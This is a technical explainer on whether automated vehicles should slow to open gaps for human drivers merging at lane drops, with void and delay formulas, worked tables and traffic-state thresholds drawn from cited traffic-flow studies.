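# When automated vehicles should make room for drivers merging at a lane drop

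## Lane drops, merging drivers and vehicles that make room

A lane drop is a place where a road loses a lane, either permanently or for as long as roadworks or a crash block it. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) classes it as a standard type of traffic bottleneck. FHWA's *An Agency Guide on How to Establish Localized Congestion Mitigation Programs* lists bridge crossings and work zones as typical locations. Drivers in the dropped lane, the one that ends, have to merge into the through lane, the one that continues. This causes no trouble on a quiet road, but on a busy one a queue builds upstream while traffic runs freely downstream. Dehman and Farooq (2021), in *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?*, cite an FHWA estimate that construction causes about 10 per cent of all road delay in the United States.

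Suppose two lanes become one. A human driver has perhaps 150 metres left in the lane that is ending, and an automated vehicle is alongside in the through lane with other cars close behind it. The automated vehicle can hold its speed, or it can slow down until the driver has room to merge ahead of it (gap creation).

Holding speed doesn't delay the automated vehicle or, for the next few seconds, the people behind it. The merging driver has to look further back for a space. If one comes along, nobody has lost much, and slowing down would have been unnecessary. If none comes, the driver brakes towards the end of the lane, perhaps stops, and eventually enters the through lane slowly. Unused road (a void) then opens up ahead of the merging car while it regains speed, which delays everyone behind.

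If the automated vehicle slows instead, the merging driver enters the through lane at close to the speed of traffic, and each driver behind in the dropped lane moves up one place. The automated vehicle passes the lane drop a second or two later than it otherwise would, and so does every follower too close behind to absorb the delay. Which choice wastes less time overall depends heavily on how full the through lane is.

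### Flow, capacity and queues

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in a given time, usually an hour. Density is the number of vehicles on a given length of lane at one instant, and density multiplied by speed gives flow. Headway is the time between the front bumpers of two successive vehicles passing the same point. The University of Idaho defines a gap as running from the rear of the leading vehicle to the front of the one behind, so it is a little shorter than the headway.

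If the headway averages 1.8 seconds, 2,000 vehicles pass in an hour. At 100 km/h a car covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so there are 20 vehicles on each kilometre of lane.

Capacity is the highest flow a lane can carry. *HCM Basic Freeway Segments* reproduces the formula from the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference. It gives 2,250 cars an hour per lane on a freeway where unimpeded drivers travel at 55 mph, rising to 2,400 at 70 mph and above. Those figures correspond to headways of 1.6 and 1.5 seconds. A round figure of 2,000 is therefore slightly cautious for a good freeway lane, but it is far too high for some work zones. *Work Zone Capacity in Missouri* reports that flow averaged only 1,295 vehicles an hour per lane just before 11 breakdowns at one site. Because capacity varies this much, the flow ratio measures how full a lane is by dividing the flow in the through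 lane by that lane's own capacity. A flow of 1,500 vehicles an hour is a ratio of 0.75 on a lane that can carry 2,000, but it is more than the Missouri lane could normally carry.

A queue forms when vehicles arrive faster than the lane drop can pass them. Two lanes with 1,100 vehicles an hour each are both comfortably below capacity, but together they bring 2,200 vehicles an hour to a single lane that can take 2,000, so the queue grows by 200 vehicles an hour. The flow out of a standing queue, called the discharge rate, is usually lower than the flow the same road carried just before. Codjoe, Thapa and Mitran, in *Queue Analysis at Work Zones From Field-Collected Data*, define the discharge rate as the average flow over the 15 minutes immediately after breakdown. The reduction in flow is called the capacity drop, and Hattori and Wada (2025), in *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway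 Lane-Drop Bottlenecks*, put it at about 10 per cent on expressways. At the Missouri site, the mean discharge rate was 1,072 vehicles an hour, about 17 per cent below the mean flow at breakdown.

In the example, a 10 per cent capacity drop cuts the outflow from 2,000 to 1,800 vehicles an hour, so the queue grows by 400 vehicles an hour instead of 200. If arrivals fall to 1,500 an hour after the first hour, the queue takes 80 minutes to clear, compared with 24 minutes without the capacity drop. A yielding vehicle that helps to prevent a breakdown, or to raise the discharge rate after one, could therefore save far more time than it loses.

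An automated vehicle may have to make room early. In Hattori and Wada's model of two lanes narrowing to one over 100 metres, the outflow settled at its reduced level about 35 seconds after congestion began. They compare this with an earlier analysis of a tunnel bottleneck, which gave roughly 20 minutes. The 35-second figure is only a rough guide, because the same settings produced a capacity drop of 26 per cent, well above what observers usually measure.

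How much of the capacity drop comes from merging is also unsettled. Hattori and Wada describe two main explanations for the drop, the disturbance from lane changes and drivers' sluggish acceleration as they leave the queue. Creating gaps can smooth a merge, but it cannot make the drivers ahead accelerate faster.

### How drivers merge without help

A merging driver watches the through lane for a space that seems long enough. Researchers call the smallest space a driver will accept the critical gap. It has a leading part, to the car in front, and a trailing part, to the car behind. *Gap Acceptance Behavior in Mandatory Lane Changes Under Congested and Uncongested Traffic* estimates the two parts separately from vehicle data recorded on Interstate 80 in California. The critical gap depends on how aggressive, hurried or impatient the driver is, and the same driver can behave differently in different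 conditions. In the example above, a car that needs 1.8 seconds to each neighbour can merge only between through-lane vehicles at least 3.6 seconds apart, and such openings are rare in a lane running at capacity.

Lee (2006), in *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges*, classifies merges from a ramp onto a congested freeway as normal, forced or cooperative. In a normal merge, the space is already there. In a forced merge, the merging driver pushes into a space that is too short, and the driver behind has to brake. In a cooperative merge, the driver behind slows first to let the merging driver in. An automated vehicle that yields deliberately creates a cooperative merge, as some human drivers already do out of courtesy.

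In the widely used lane-change model MOBIL, politeness restrains the vehicle that wants to change lanes but does not make a vehicle in the next lane slow down and open a space. A simulated vehicle changes lanes if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit and the move brings a large enough gain in acceleration. The gain counts the vehicle's own acceleration plus that of the followers in the old and new lanes, with the followers' share weighted by a "politeness factor" between 0 and 1. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *FORESEE*, ran MOBIL at full politeness on a simulated highway with three lanes each way and a stationary obstacle in the right lane. The simulated vehicles started looking for a space only when they met the obstacle or the congestion behind it, which was typically too late, and the number stuck there rose sharply with traffic density.

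Real drivers in a queue can take turns merging without a signal or ramp meter. Cassidy and Ahn (2004), in *Driver Turn-Taking Behavior in Congested Freeway Merges*, counted vehicles at four on-ramps, three near San Francisco and one in Toronto, while a queue from further downstream covered both the ramp and the freeway. At the Powell Street ramp in California, about 1.14 ramp vehicles entered for each vehicle in the adjacent freeway lane, which is close to strict alternation. The ratio was the same on an ordinary afternoon and on a day when an incident downstream made the queue much denser. These were on-ramps, so the evidence applies to lane drops only by analogy, but it suggests that an automated vehicle that lets one driver in during a slow queue may change very little.

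In early merging, drivers leave the dropped lane well upstream, soon after the first warning sign. In late merging, or zipper merging, they use both lanes up to the lane drop and then alternate. *Zipper merge*, the Minnesota Department of Transportation's advice to motorists, recommends the zipper when traffic is heavy and slow, and moving over sooner when traffic runs at highway speed without a backup. The zipper appeals partly because it is fair. As FHWA's *Localized Bottleneck Reduction Program* explains, a driver who is tenth in a lane knows that they will be twentieth through the merge.

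Early and late merging both have weaknesses. Jiang, Xie and colleagues, in *Cooperative Car-Following and Merging*, note that drivers often stop complying with early merging as congestion builds, and that taking turns at the merge point can leave some gaps dangerously short and others wastefully long. Dehman and Farooq add that early merging at a congested site pushes the queue further upstream. In the extreme case, it works almost like late merging with the merge point moved back. MnDOT credits the zipper merge with reducing the length of backups by as much as 40 per cent, but the same number of cars takes up less road in two lanes than in one, so a shorter queue need not mean a shorter wait.

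When drivers merge early, a yielding vehicle encounters them along a long approach, often at high speed, whereas when they merge late, it encounters them at one point, where traffic is slow.

### Three meanings of "cooperative"

Studies of automated vehicles at lane drops use the word "cooperative" for three different things.

*Gap creation* means opening a space for a particular vehicle. In the usual version, which Dehman and Farooq describe, a car in the closed lane signals and the vehicle just behind it in the adjacent lane slows down. The vehicles behind that one may have to slow too. If two cars are waiting to merge, the nearest through-lane vehicle may be too far forward to help and speed on. The vehicle behind it then has to determine which of the two it can help more easily.

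Under a simple gap-creation rule from Jiang and colleagues, automated vehicles follow the nearest vehicle ahead in either lane, as if all the traffic were already in single file. When an automated vehicle in the through lane has a human driver as its nearest leader in the dropped lane, it aims for a time gap of 2.0 seconds. Its normal target is 1.0 second behind a vehicle that broadcasts its movements and about 1.7 seconds behind one that does not, so the rule adds 1.0 second in the first case and about 0.3 seconds in the second. The rule requires automatic control of speed but not of steering.

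*Early lane choice* means using shared data to pick a good lane well before any conflict arises. FORESEE, the method that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues propose, uses radio messages about traffic ahead to sort vehicles into lanes by desired speed. They call this cooperative lane changing and warn that it "should not be confused" with manoeuvres that two or more vehicles negotiate and carry out together. Dehman and Farooq cite a system that advised drivers which lane to use at several road layouts, including a lane drop, and cut total travel time by 49 per cent. That saving did not come from making room for merging drivers, because the system did not require any vehicle to open a gap.

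*Full coordination* means controlling the whole stream of traffic, and it requires every vehicle to be automated. In the New England Merge, which Jiang and colleagues use as a benchmark, vehicles in both lanes double their usual gaps over 1,520 metres, and those in the dropped lane line up with the spaces beside them. By the end, vehicles from the two lanes can merge alternately at speed. A human driver who ignored the scheme could break the pattern. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) cites a review of 44 studies of merging control, which found that models assuming full automation systematically fail on multilane roads, where human drivers change lanes freely and the gaps they will accept are uncertain.

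Only results on gap creation bear directly on when an automated vehicle should make room for a human driver. Results on early lane choice and full coordination are evidence by analogy and should be labelled as such wherever they appear. They can show how much time traffic loses at a lane drop and how much better organisation might recover, but they cannot show that slowing down for one driver recovers any of that time.

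Jiang and colleagues compared their method with the New England Merge using automated vehicles only, so that comparison belongs under full coordination. Their runs with human drivers are much more relevant here, and they vary the penetration rate (the share of vehicles that are automated and able to yield). In those runs, however, the automated vehicles in both lanes also follow leaders in either lane, and no run removes only the extra courtesy gap. The study therefore supports the combined method but does not show how much of the benefit comes from yielding.

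### Lane drops, on-ramps and weaving sections

Much of the evidence on merging comes from on-ramps and weaving sections rather than lane drops. An on-ramp brings traffic in from another road. A weaving section is an on-ramp followed closely by an off-ramp, so vehicles joining the road have to cross paths with vehicles leaving it.

Hattori and Wada apply the same model to lane drops and on-ramps because they regard both as bottlenecks caused mainly by the loss of a lane. They acknowledge that individual vehicles manoeuvre differently in the two places. That difference may hardly matter for predicting the length of a queue, but it matters a good deal for yielding, which is an individual manoeuvre.

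At a lane drop, the two streams have usually been running side by side at similar speeds, and a driver who reads the signs can merge anywhere along the approach. A driver on a ramp meets the through lane late, often while still accelerating, and has only a short stretch in which to merge. FHWA's guide lists short acceleration ramps among the factors that worsen on-ramp bottlenecks. A vehicle yielding at a ramp gets less warning and may have to slow more, but it can often move over a lane instead, which is impossible where two lanes become one. The number of merging drivers can also differ. Where two equally busy lanes become one, half the traffic has to merge, so a vehicle that yields to every driver who wants to merge would be yielding constantly.

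Weaving sections are even less like lane drops. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) describe entering, exiting and through vehicles competing for the same short stretch of road, where a through vehicle in the outer lane can stay there or move inward to avoid the conflict. Some of the traffic then exits and frees road space, which doesn't happen at a lane drop. The location of lane changes also has a strong effect in weaving sections. *An Empirical and Theoretical Study of Freeway Weave Bottlenecks* traces breakdowns and changes in discharge rate at two sites to shifts in where drivers changed lanes. The results from Wang and colleagues apply to gap creation at a lane drop only by analogy, because the road layout is different and their automated vehicles help by choosing lanes.

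The basic mechanism does carry over. Chen and Ahn (2018), in *Capacity-drop at extended bottlenecks*, analyse merges, diverges and weaving sections together because in all of them a vehicle that changes lanes at low speed leaves a void. The numbers carry over much less well, even between on-ramps. At the four on-ramps that Cassidy and Ahn observed, between 0.19 and 0.41 ramp vehicles entered for each freeway vehicle, counted across all the regular freeway lanes. The ratio depended on the number of lanes, the layout of the ramp and how traffic spread across the road.

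## What one gap costs and what it saves

The cost of a gap depends mainly on how fast the merging driver enters it. *Harnessing connected and automated vehicle technologies to control lane changes* (Chen, Srivastava and Ahn, 2021) calculates that cost for one through lane joined by a one-lane on-ramp, with traffic flowing freely on both. It does not model a lane drop, so applying its results to one is an inference.

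The inference has some support. Chen and colleagues take their account of voids from *Lane-changing in traffic streams* (Laval and Daganzo, 2006), which proposed it for freeway bottlenecks in general. An earlier working paper, *Multi-Lane Hybrid Traffic Flow Model* (Laval and Daganzo, 2004), tested the idea on a simulated three-lane freeway that loses a lane. Flow fell by 8.3 per cent once a queue had formed, which is within the range of 6 to 12 per cent recorded at real lane drops on the M4 near London and on I-494 in Minneapolis. But the simulated drivers changed lanes because the next lane was moving faster, not because their own was ending, so the match supports the void mechanism more than it supports any account of how drivers merge. *Improving Traffic Flow Efficiency at Motorway Lane Drops by Influencing Lateral Flows* (Nagalur Subraveti, Knoop and van Arem, 2020) also attributes the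 lower discharge rate at lane drops to lane changes by merging vehicles.

### The void ahead of a slow merge

Chen and colleagues set the through-lane speed, u, at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a merging car's acceleration, a, at 2 m/s². The shortest steady headway, h₀, is 1.8 seconds, which gives a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour.

Suppose a car merges at 13.8 m/s, about 50 km/h. It needs 8.1 seconds to reach 30 m/s and covers 177 metres in that time. A car already travelling at 30 m/s covers the same distance in 5.9 seconds. The merging car therefore drops 2.2 seconds further behind the car ahead. This extra gap is the void, and nobody can overtake to use it in a single lane.

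For any merging speed v₀, the car takes (u − v₀)/a to accelerate and covers a distance of (u² − v₀²)/(2a). Dividing that distance by u gives the time a car at full speed would take. The void, o, is the difference between the two times:

o = (u − v₀)/a − (u² − v₀²)/(2ua) = (u − v₀)²/(2ua)

The void depends on the square of the speed difference, so raising the merging speed shortens it most when that speed is low. Raising the merging speed from 4.5 to 9 m/s removes 1.7 seconds of void, while raising it from 20.5 to 25 m/s removes only about half a second.

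To merge without slowing anyone behind, the car needs a normal headway to its leader, plus the void, plus a normal headway for its follower:

H₀ = h₀ + o + h₀ = 2h₀ + o

At 13.8 m/s, H₀ is 5.8 seconds, or about 174 metres of road at full speed. Only the void is lost, which is less than half of this time. The rest would be used anyway, because the merging car and its follower both have to pass the lane drop at some point, and each takes up 1.8 seconds whenever it does.

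A car that merges at 25 m/s leaves a void of 0.2 seconds, against 5.4 seconds for one that merges at 4.5 m/s. The 5.2-second difference is enough time for nearly three more vehicles to pass. A yielding vehicle can save this time by allowing an early, fast merge for a driver who would otherwise have braked to a very low speed at the end of the lane.

Yielding saves no road time if the merging speed stays the same. Suppose a car forces its way in at 13.8 m/s, ahead of a vehicle that was 2.4 seconds behind its leader. That vehicle ends up 3.4 seconds late, because it now has to be 5.8 seconds behind the same leader. If it had slowed beforehand and opened the whole gap, it would also have ended up 3.4 seconds late. Slowing in advance does have some benefit for safety and comfort, because it replaces hard braking with gentle braking.

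### How the delay spreads to followers

Each vehicle behind the yielding one absorbs part of the delay by using up its spare headway. A driver needs a headway of 1.8 seconds, and the average at 1,500 vehicles an hour is 2.4 seconds, so each vehicle has 0.6 seconds to spare. If the yielding vehicle loses 3.4 seconds, the next loses 2.8, the four after that lose 2.2, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4, and the seventh loses nothing. Together the six delayed vehicles lose about 11 vehicle-seconds, where a vehicle-second is one second lost by one vehicle.

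The table shows the same calculation for other speeds and flows. The voids and headways follow directly from Chen and colleagues' formulas. The delays are illustrative, calculated with their settings and on the assumption that through vehicles are evenly spaced.

| Merging speed | Void | Headway for an undisturbed merge | Delay at 1,000 vehicles/h | Delay at 1,500 vehicles/h | Delay at 1,800 vehicles/h |
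|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s | 5.4 s | 9.0 s | 11 vehicle-seconds | 40 vehicle-seconds | 127 vehicle-seconds |
| 13.8 m/s | 2.2 s | 5.8 s | 2.6 vehicle-seconds | 11 vehicle-seconds | 38 vehicle-seconds |
| 25 m/s | 0.2 s | 3.8 s | 0.2 vehicle-seconds | 2.4 vehicle-seconds | 9 vehicle-seconds |

At 1,500 vehicles an hour, a vehicle that opens a gap for a driver merging at 25 m/s delays the through lane by a total of 2.4 vehicle-seconds, including 1.4 seconds of its own delay. If the driver would otherwise have entered at 4.5 m/s, the gap prevents 40 vehicle-seconds of delay in the through lane, a net saving of more than 37. The merging driver also saves time. If a large enough space was coming anyway, though, the delay from opening the gap has no benefit.

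A slow merge causes more delay as flow rises. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, one merge at 4.5 m/s delays 36 vehicles, and the lane takes 72 seconds to recover. If another driver merges slowly within that time, the delays add up. At 2,000 vehicles an hour there is no spare headway, so any delay passes back from vehicle to vehicle until the flow eases.

### Collecting spare headway into one gap

Much of the spare headway on a busy road is useless to a merging driver because it is split into pieces that are too small. If six vehicles each have 0.6 seconds to spare, the total is 3.6 seconds, but none of them leaves room for a merge. Chen and colleagues propose combining these pieces, a strategy they call gap redistribution. An automated vehicle travels slightly below full speed for a while. The vehicles behind it catch up until they are 1.8 seconds apart, and their spare headway becomes one long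 gap ahead of the automated vehicle. Chen and colleagues recommend finishing this upstream, so that the through lane is back at full speed when the driver merges.

The number of merges this can serve follows from an hour's worth of road time. At a through flow of 1,500:

1. An hour contains 3,600 seconds.
2. The 1,500 through vehicles need 1.8 seconds each, or 2,700 seconds in total, which leaves 900.
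3. A merge at 13.8 m/s uses 1.8 seconds for the car and 2.19 for its void, or 3.99 seconds.
4. Dividing 900 by 3.99 gives 226 merges an hour.

With C for capacity and γ for the flow ratio, the general formula for merges one at a time is:

merges per hour = C(1 − γ) / (1 + o/h₀)

| Through flow (vehicles/h) | Flow ratio | Spare headway per vehicle | Through vehicles per merge | Merges per hour at 13.8 m/s | Total flow (vehicles/h) |
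|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.8 s | 2.2 | about 450 | about 1,450 |
| 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.6 s | 6.6 | 226 | 1,726 |
| 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.2 s | 20 | 90 | 1,890 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 | none available | 0 | 2,000 |

A real road would reach these upper limits only if every gap were exactly the right length and a driver were ready to use it. Redistribution adds no road time, so it cannot help at 2,000 vehicles an hour.

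Where two equally busy lanes become one, one driver has to merge for every through vehicle. Each pair then takes up H₀, so each lane can carry at most 3,600/H₀ vehicles an hour before delays start to accumulate. That limit is 945 per lane if drivers merge at 25 m/s, 622 at 13.8 m/s (about 50 km/h) and 399 at 4.5 m/s. Two lanes with 750 vehicles an hour each therefore exceed the limit if drivers merge one at a time at 50 km/h, even though their combined 1,500 vehicles an hour is below the 2,000 that the remaining lane can carry.

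Chen and colleagues also compare their strategies with two extremes of uncontrolled traffic, and one result weakens the case for yielding. Single merges into prepared gaps let more traffic through than when merging drivers wait for a gap long enough to disturb nobody. But they let less through than when drivers force their way into a through lane that is already full and a queue forms behind them, even if automated merging cars help to close their own voids. In a queue, the slowdown behind one merging car overlaps with the void of the next, so less road goes unused.

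For 226 merges an hour at 13.8 m/s, the formula for forced merging gives an average void of 1.5 seconds and a total flow of about 1,810 vehicles an hour, compared with 2.2 seconds and 1,726 vehicles an hour with prepared gaps. If the queue slows merging drivers to 4.5 m/s, the same formula gives a void of 3.6 seconds and a total flow of about 1,550 vehicles an hour, which is lower than with prepared gaps. Prepared gaps therefore increase throughput only if they keep merging speeds well above what drivers would manage in the queue. They also mean that the traffic behind does not have to stop and start.

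### How many automated vehicles redistribution needs

Each gap needs an automated vehicle to open it. At a through flow of 1,500, one merge uses the spare headway of 6.6 through vehicles, so at least one vehicle in 6.6 has to be automated, a penetration rate of about 15 per cent. In lighter traffic each vehicle has more headway to spare, the groups are smaller, and a larger share of them has to be automated. For a penetration rate p, and merges one at a time, this sets a lower limit on the flow ratio:

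lowest flow ratio = 1 / (1 + p(1 + o/h₀))

At 13.8 m/s, the limit is about 0.69 of capacity when 20 per cent of vehicles are automated and 0.90 when 5 per cent are. For a lane with a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour, the limits are about 1,390 and 1,800.

Below the limit, automated vehicles can open fewer gaps than the road has room for. If 1,000 vehicles pass each hour and 20 per cent are automated, those 200 can serve 200 merges, while the spare headway would allow about 450. Above the limit, spare headway runs out before automated vehicles do. The number of merges that automated vehicles can serve therefore peaks at the limit, at 277 an hour when 20 per cent of vehicles are automated and 90 an hour when 5 per cent are.

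The limit is lower when drivers merge slowly, so a low limit does not indicate good conditions. If 20 per cent of vehicles are automated, the limit is 0.55 when drivers merge at 4.5 m/s and 0.82 when they merge at 25 m/s. Slow merges take up so much road time that few fit into an hour, and a few automated vehicles can make room for all of them.

In light traffic many drivers need no help, because headways vary. Chen and colleagues assume that spare headway follows an exponential distribution, in which most values are small but a few are very long. If h is the average headway, the chance that any one headway is long enough for an undisturbed merge is:

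P = exp(−(H₀ − h₀)/(h − h₀))

For a merge at 13.8 m/s, 48 per cent of headways are long enough at 500 vehicles an hour and 11 per cent at 1,000. For a merge at 25 m/s, the figures are 69 and 33 per cent. Drivers also accept spaces shorter than H₀ and leave the follower to adjust. If they accept 3.6 seconds, 37 per cent of headways are long enough at 1,000 vehicles an hour.

This argument weakens well before the flow reaches the limit. At 1,390 vehicles an hour, the limit for 20 per cent penetration, fewer than 1 per cent of headways allow an undisturbed merge at 13.8 m/s, and 8 per cent allow one at 25 m/s. Between about 1,000 and 1,400 vehicles an hour, there may be too few automated vehicles to serve every merging driver, even though natural gaps are too scarce for drivers to manage without them. The formula also treats gaps as if they passed a waiting driver one after another. At a lane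 drop, a driver moving at the same speed as the through lane stays beside the same gap and has to speed up or slow down to reach another, although the long approach gives more time to do so.

### Several drivers in one gap

When several cars merge into one gap close behind each other, only the first has to leave a void. The others follow it at normal headways and accelerate as it does. For n cars the gap has to be:

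H₀ = n·h₀ + o + h₀

Five cars merging at 13.8 m/s need a 13-second gap. The void is still 2.2 seconds, or 0.44 seconds per car. At a through flow of 1,500 vehicles an hour, five-car gaps can serve about 400 merges an hour instead of 226. They also require fewer automated vehicles, since each one makes room for five drivers. The lower limit on the flow ratio falls to about 0.45 when 20 per cent of vehicles are automated and 0.76 when 5 per cent are.

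Longer gaps, however, delay the through lane more. At 1,500 vehicles an hour, the vehicle that opens a gap for five merging vehicles loses 10.6 seconds, and the delay reaches 18 vehicles. The total is about 99 vehicle-seconds, or 20 per merge, compared with 11 for a single merge. Total delay grows roughly with the square of the extra gap, because a longer gap delays more followers and delays each one longer. Single gaps therefore cause less delay per merge, and are the better choice as long as they can accommodate all the merging drivers. Batches become worthwhile when single gaps would use up the lane's road time.

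Drivers can share a void only if they time their merges correctly. When a car in a slow line accelerates, the car behind it responds a moment later and a little further back, so the acceleration travels upstream as a wave, at 5 m/s in this model. Chen and colleagues place each merge on that wave, so each driver merges about 7 metres further back than the one before and about a second and a half later. On a ramp, they propose holding the cars at a signal and releasing them in a batch. A lane drop has no such signal, although its merging drivers are already in line. If those drivers hesitate or leave long spaces between them, each may create a new void, which would reduce the calculated saving.

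Road length does little to limit batch size, since a merging section of 50 to 500 metres has room for 7 to 71 cars at jam spacing. Chen and colleagues use batches of five in their main comparisons and doubt that through drivers would accept very large ones.

The third strategy, gap closure, does not help a human merging driver because the merging car must be automated to enter at a shorter headway than normal and then briefly drive faster than traffic in the through lane to catch up.

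### A discharge rate that depends on merging speed

Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, reach a similar result by a different route. They also study an on-ramp, and the automated vehicle in their study is the one that merges. They watch a fixed point on the through lane from the arrival of one ramp car to the arrival of the next. Normal traffic passes first, then comes the empty road ahead of the merging car, then the slow vehicles behind it, and then a stretch in which those vehicles leave at full capacity. Averaging the flow over the whole cycle gives:

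discharge rate = μ(1 − r(u − v₀)²/(2au))

Here μ is the highest rate the lane can discharge and r is the number of merges per second. The fraction is the void formula again, so r times the void is the share of time wasted. With 226 merges an hour and a void of 2.19 seconds, voids waste 13.7 per cent of each hour, and a lane that could discharge 2,000 vehicles an hour discharges 1,726. Chen and colleagues' formula gives the same total, but both models assign the same void to each merge, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

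Tang and Hu's main contribution here is to test the formula against real traffic. They used vehicle paths recorded on Interstate 80 in California on 13 April 2005, in the right-hand through lane and the ramp lane beside it. From 4:00 to 4:15 p.m., ramp cars merged at about 24 km/h into traffic whose cruising speed was 48 km/h. The formula gave a discharge rate of 1,174 vehicles an hour for this period, and the observed rate was 1,120, a difference of 4.8 per cent. From 5:00 to 5:30 p.m., the formula gave 1,230 and the observed rate was 1,294, a difference of 4.9 per cent. Ignoring voids and using the lane's maximum of 1,538 would have overestimated the two observed rates by 37.3 and 18.9 per cent.

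The formula clearly improves on a fixed capacity, but two periods at one ramp are a weak test. The first estimate was too high and the second too low. Between them, the observed rate rose by 174 vehicles an hour and the calculated rate by only 56. Tang and Hu also took the merging speeds, acceleration and maximum rate from the recordings they were trying to match. The traffic was slow throughout, with voids of about one second, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the formula works when a driver merges at 90 km/h into a lane moving at 108.

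In Tang and Hu's simulations, a ramp car that merges early also merges slowly. At a demand of 1,600 vehicles an hour, 15 per cent of them from the ramp, total delay was 141 vehicle-seconds when cars took the first acceptable gap and 131 when they waited until the end of the lane. Choosing the merging point to minimise delay reduced it to 120. At a lane drop, a car that merges early normally merges fast, so the extra delay they found from early merging does not apply there.

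When total demand was below 1,400 vehicles an hour, minimising delay led to the same decisions as taking the first acceptable gap. Tang and Hu suggest that large gaps are easy to find at that demand, but their own formula for an acceptable gap makes this doubtful. At 1,400 vehicles an hour, a ramp car travelling at 56 km/h would need a headway of about 9 seconds, and only about one headway in twenty would be that long. The 1,400 figure comes from one simulated ramp and is a poor guide to the demand below which drivers at a lane drop can manage without help.

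### How far the assumptions hold

Both models give every merging car the same acceleration. The void is inversely proportional to acceleration, so a truck that accelerates at 1 m/s² leaves a void of 4.4 seconds for a merge at 13.8 m/s, twice as long as a car's. In *Capacity drops at merges*, Leclercq, Knoop and colleagues (2016) use 1 m/s² for trucks and 2 m/s² for cars, and find that acceleration and the share of trucks affect the capacity of a merge more than any other parameter they tested. Hattori and Wada likewise find that slower acceleration enlarges the capacity drop in their lane-drop model. Helping a truck merge at speed could therefore save far more than helping a car, if the truck can reach that speed.

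Adding up full voids also overestimates the lost capacity in dense traffic, because the slowdown behind one merging car can reach a void further upstream and partly fill it, as in the forced merges above. Leclercq and colleagues report that accounting for this raised the calculated capacity of a merge by 15 to 20 per cent, with all other settings unchanged. Each yield would therefore save less in a queue, where merges come close together.

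Another assumption makes yielding look less disruptive than it is. Both models use Newell's car-following rule, under which each driver repeats the movements of the car ahead after a fixed delay and distance. Real drivers respond less promptly. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, filmed two weaving sections in Nanjing from drones and looked for drivers who were slow to accelerate after slowing down. At the first site, about a quarter of drivers hesitated, for an average of 2.7 seconds beyond the normal reaction time. Each hesitation opened another void, whose length is the duration of the hesitation multiplied by the speed the driver still has to regain.

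A yielding vehicle can cause such voids among the drivers behind it. If it slows them from 30 to 25 m/s and one of them hesitates for 2.7 seconds before speeding up again, the gap ahead of that driver grows by 13.5 metres, or about 0.45 seconds at full speed. If it slows them to 10 m/s, the same hesitation adds 54 metres, or 1.8 seconds, nearly as much as the void from a merge at 50 km/h. These figures are only indicative, because Han and colleagues observed drivers in congestion, but they are a reason to slow slightly over a long distance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers can amplify a disturbance, which would require longer gaps than the ones they calculated.

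Merging drivers may leave a smaller void than the models assume, because many accept a short headway at first and restore a normal one gradually, a habit that traffic researchers call relaxation. If a driver enters at 80 per cent of the normal headway, the void after a merge at 13.8 m/s shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8 seconds. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics* (2019) finds, in simulations of a two-lane highway with an on-ramp, that the discharge rate rises as drivers take longer to restore their headway. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which a merge at close to the speed of the through lane briefly raised flow for the same reason.

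Drivers may also enter before the gap has fully opened. In *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026), a simulated driver accepted a gap of 12 metres in front of a cooperative automated vehicle but needed about 23 metres in front of a human-driven one. Both gaps are far shorter than the 174 metres required for an undisturbed merge at 50 km/h. When a driver takes such a gap, the automated vehicle has to finish slowing at the merge itself, where its braking disturbs the traffic behind.

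Chen and colleagues space the automated vehicles evenly through the traffic, so at 20 per cent penetration every fifth vehicle is automated. If automated vehicles arrived at random, about a third of all groups of five would contain none, and their spare headway would go unused. Other groups would contain two or three but have only enough spare headway for one merge. Chen and colleagues expect their strategies to work less well in such irregular traffic but do not calculate by how much. They also warn that long groups without a gap could severely delay some merging drivers, even when total delay falls.

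## Telling whether the road is too empty or too full for yielding to pay

Upstream of a lane drop, the through lane's flow alone is too low a measure of how full the road is. A yielding rule should therefore add the flows of both lanes and divide by the through lane's capacity. If each lane carries 800 vehicles an hour and the through lane's capacity is 2,000, the ratio is 0.8, whereas counting only the through lane's flow would give 0.4.

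The table separates four traffic states by this combined ratio. Its figures are illustrative and assume two lanes that narrow to one, with a free speed of 108 km/h. The boundaries between states are rules of thumb that need adjusting to each site.

| State | Combined flow ratio | Speed | Density | What one yield changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | below 0.5 | about 108 km/h | below 9 vehicles/km past the lane drop | usually nothing |
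| Busy but below capacity | 0.5 to 0.8 | about 108 km/h, with dips where drivers merge | 9 to 15 vehicles/km past the lane drop | the merging speed and the followers' delay |
| Edge of breakdown | above 0.8 | still high but unsteady | above 15 vehicles/km and rising | the chance that a queue forms |
| Standing queue | no longer a guide | about 11 km/h upstream | about 80 vehicles/km in each lane upstream | who waits |

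### Free flow and busy traffic

At a combined flow of 1,000 vehicles an hour, the through lane upstream carries about 500, and 69 per cent of headways already allow an undisturbed merge at 25 m/s. Most yields would therefore open a gap for a driver who already had one. Yielding does help a driver who nears the end of the dropped lane beside a cluster of cars, and it delays the followers very little because they have plenty of spare headway.

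Flow and density are better guides to where free flow ends than speed, which is a poor guide because drivers keep close to their chosen speed well after gaps have become scarce.

Yielding saves time most reliably at ratios between about 0.5 and 0.8, where merging drivers find too few natural gaps but followers can still absorb a delay. It helps both the merging driver and the through-lane drivers who would otherwise have followed a slow merge.

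The upper boundary depends on how fast drivers merge. For two equally busy lanes, the limits given earlier for single merges give a combined ratio of about 0.95 at 25 m/s (90 km/h), but only 0.62 at 50 km/h. Where drivers usually merge slowly, the road can be too full for yielding to help even at a flow that looks manageable, so merging speed is worth measuring as well as flow.

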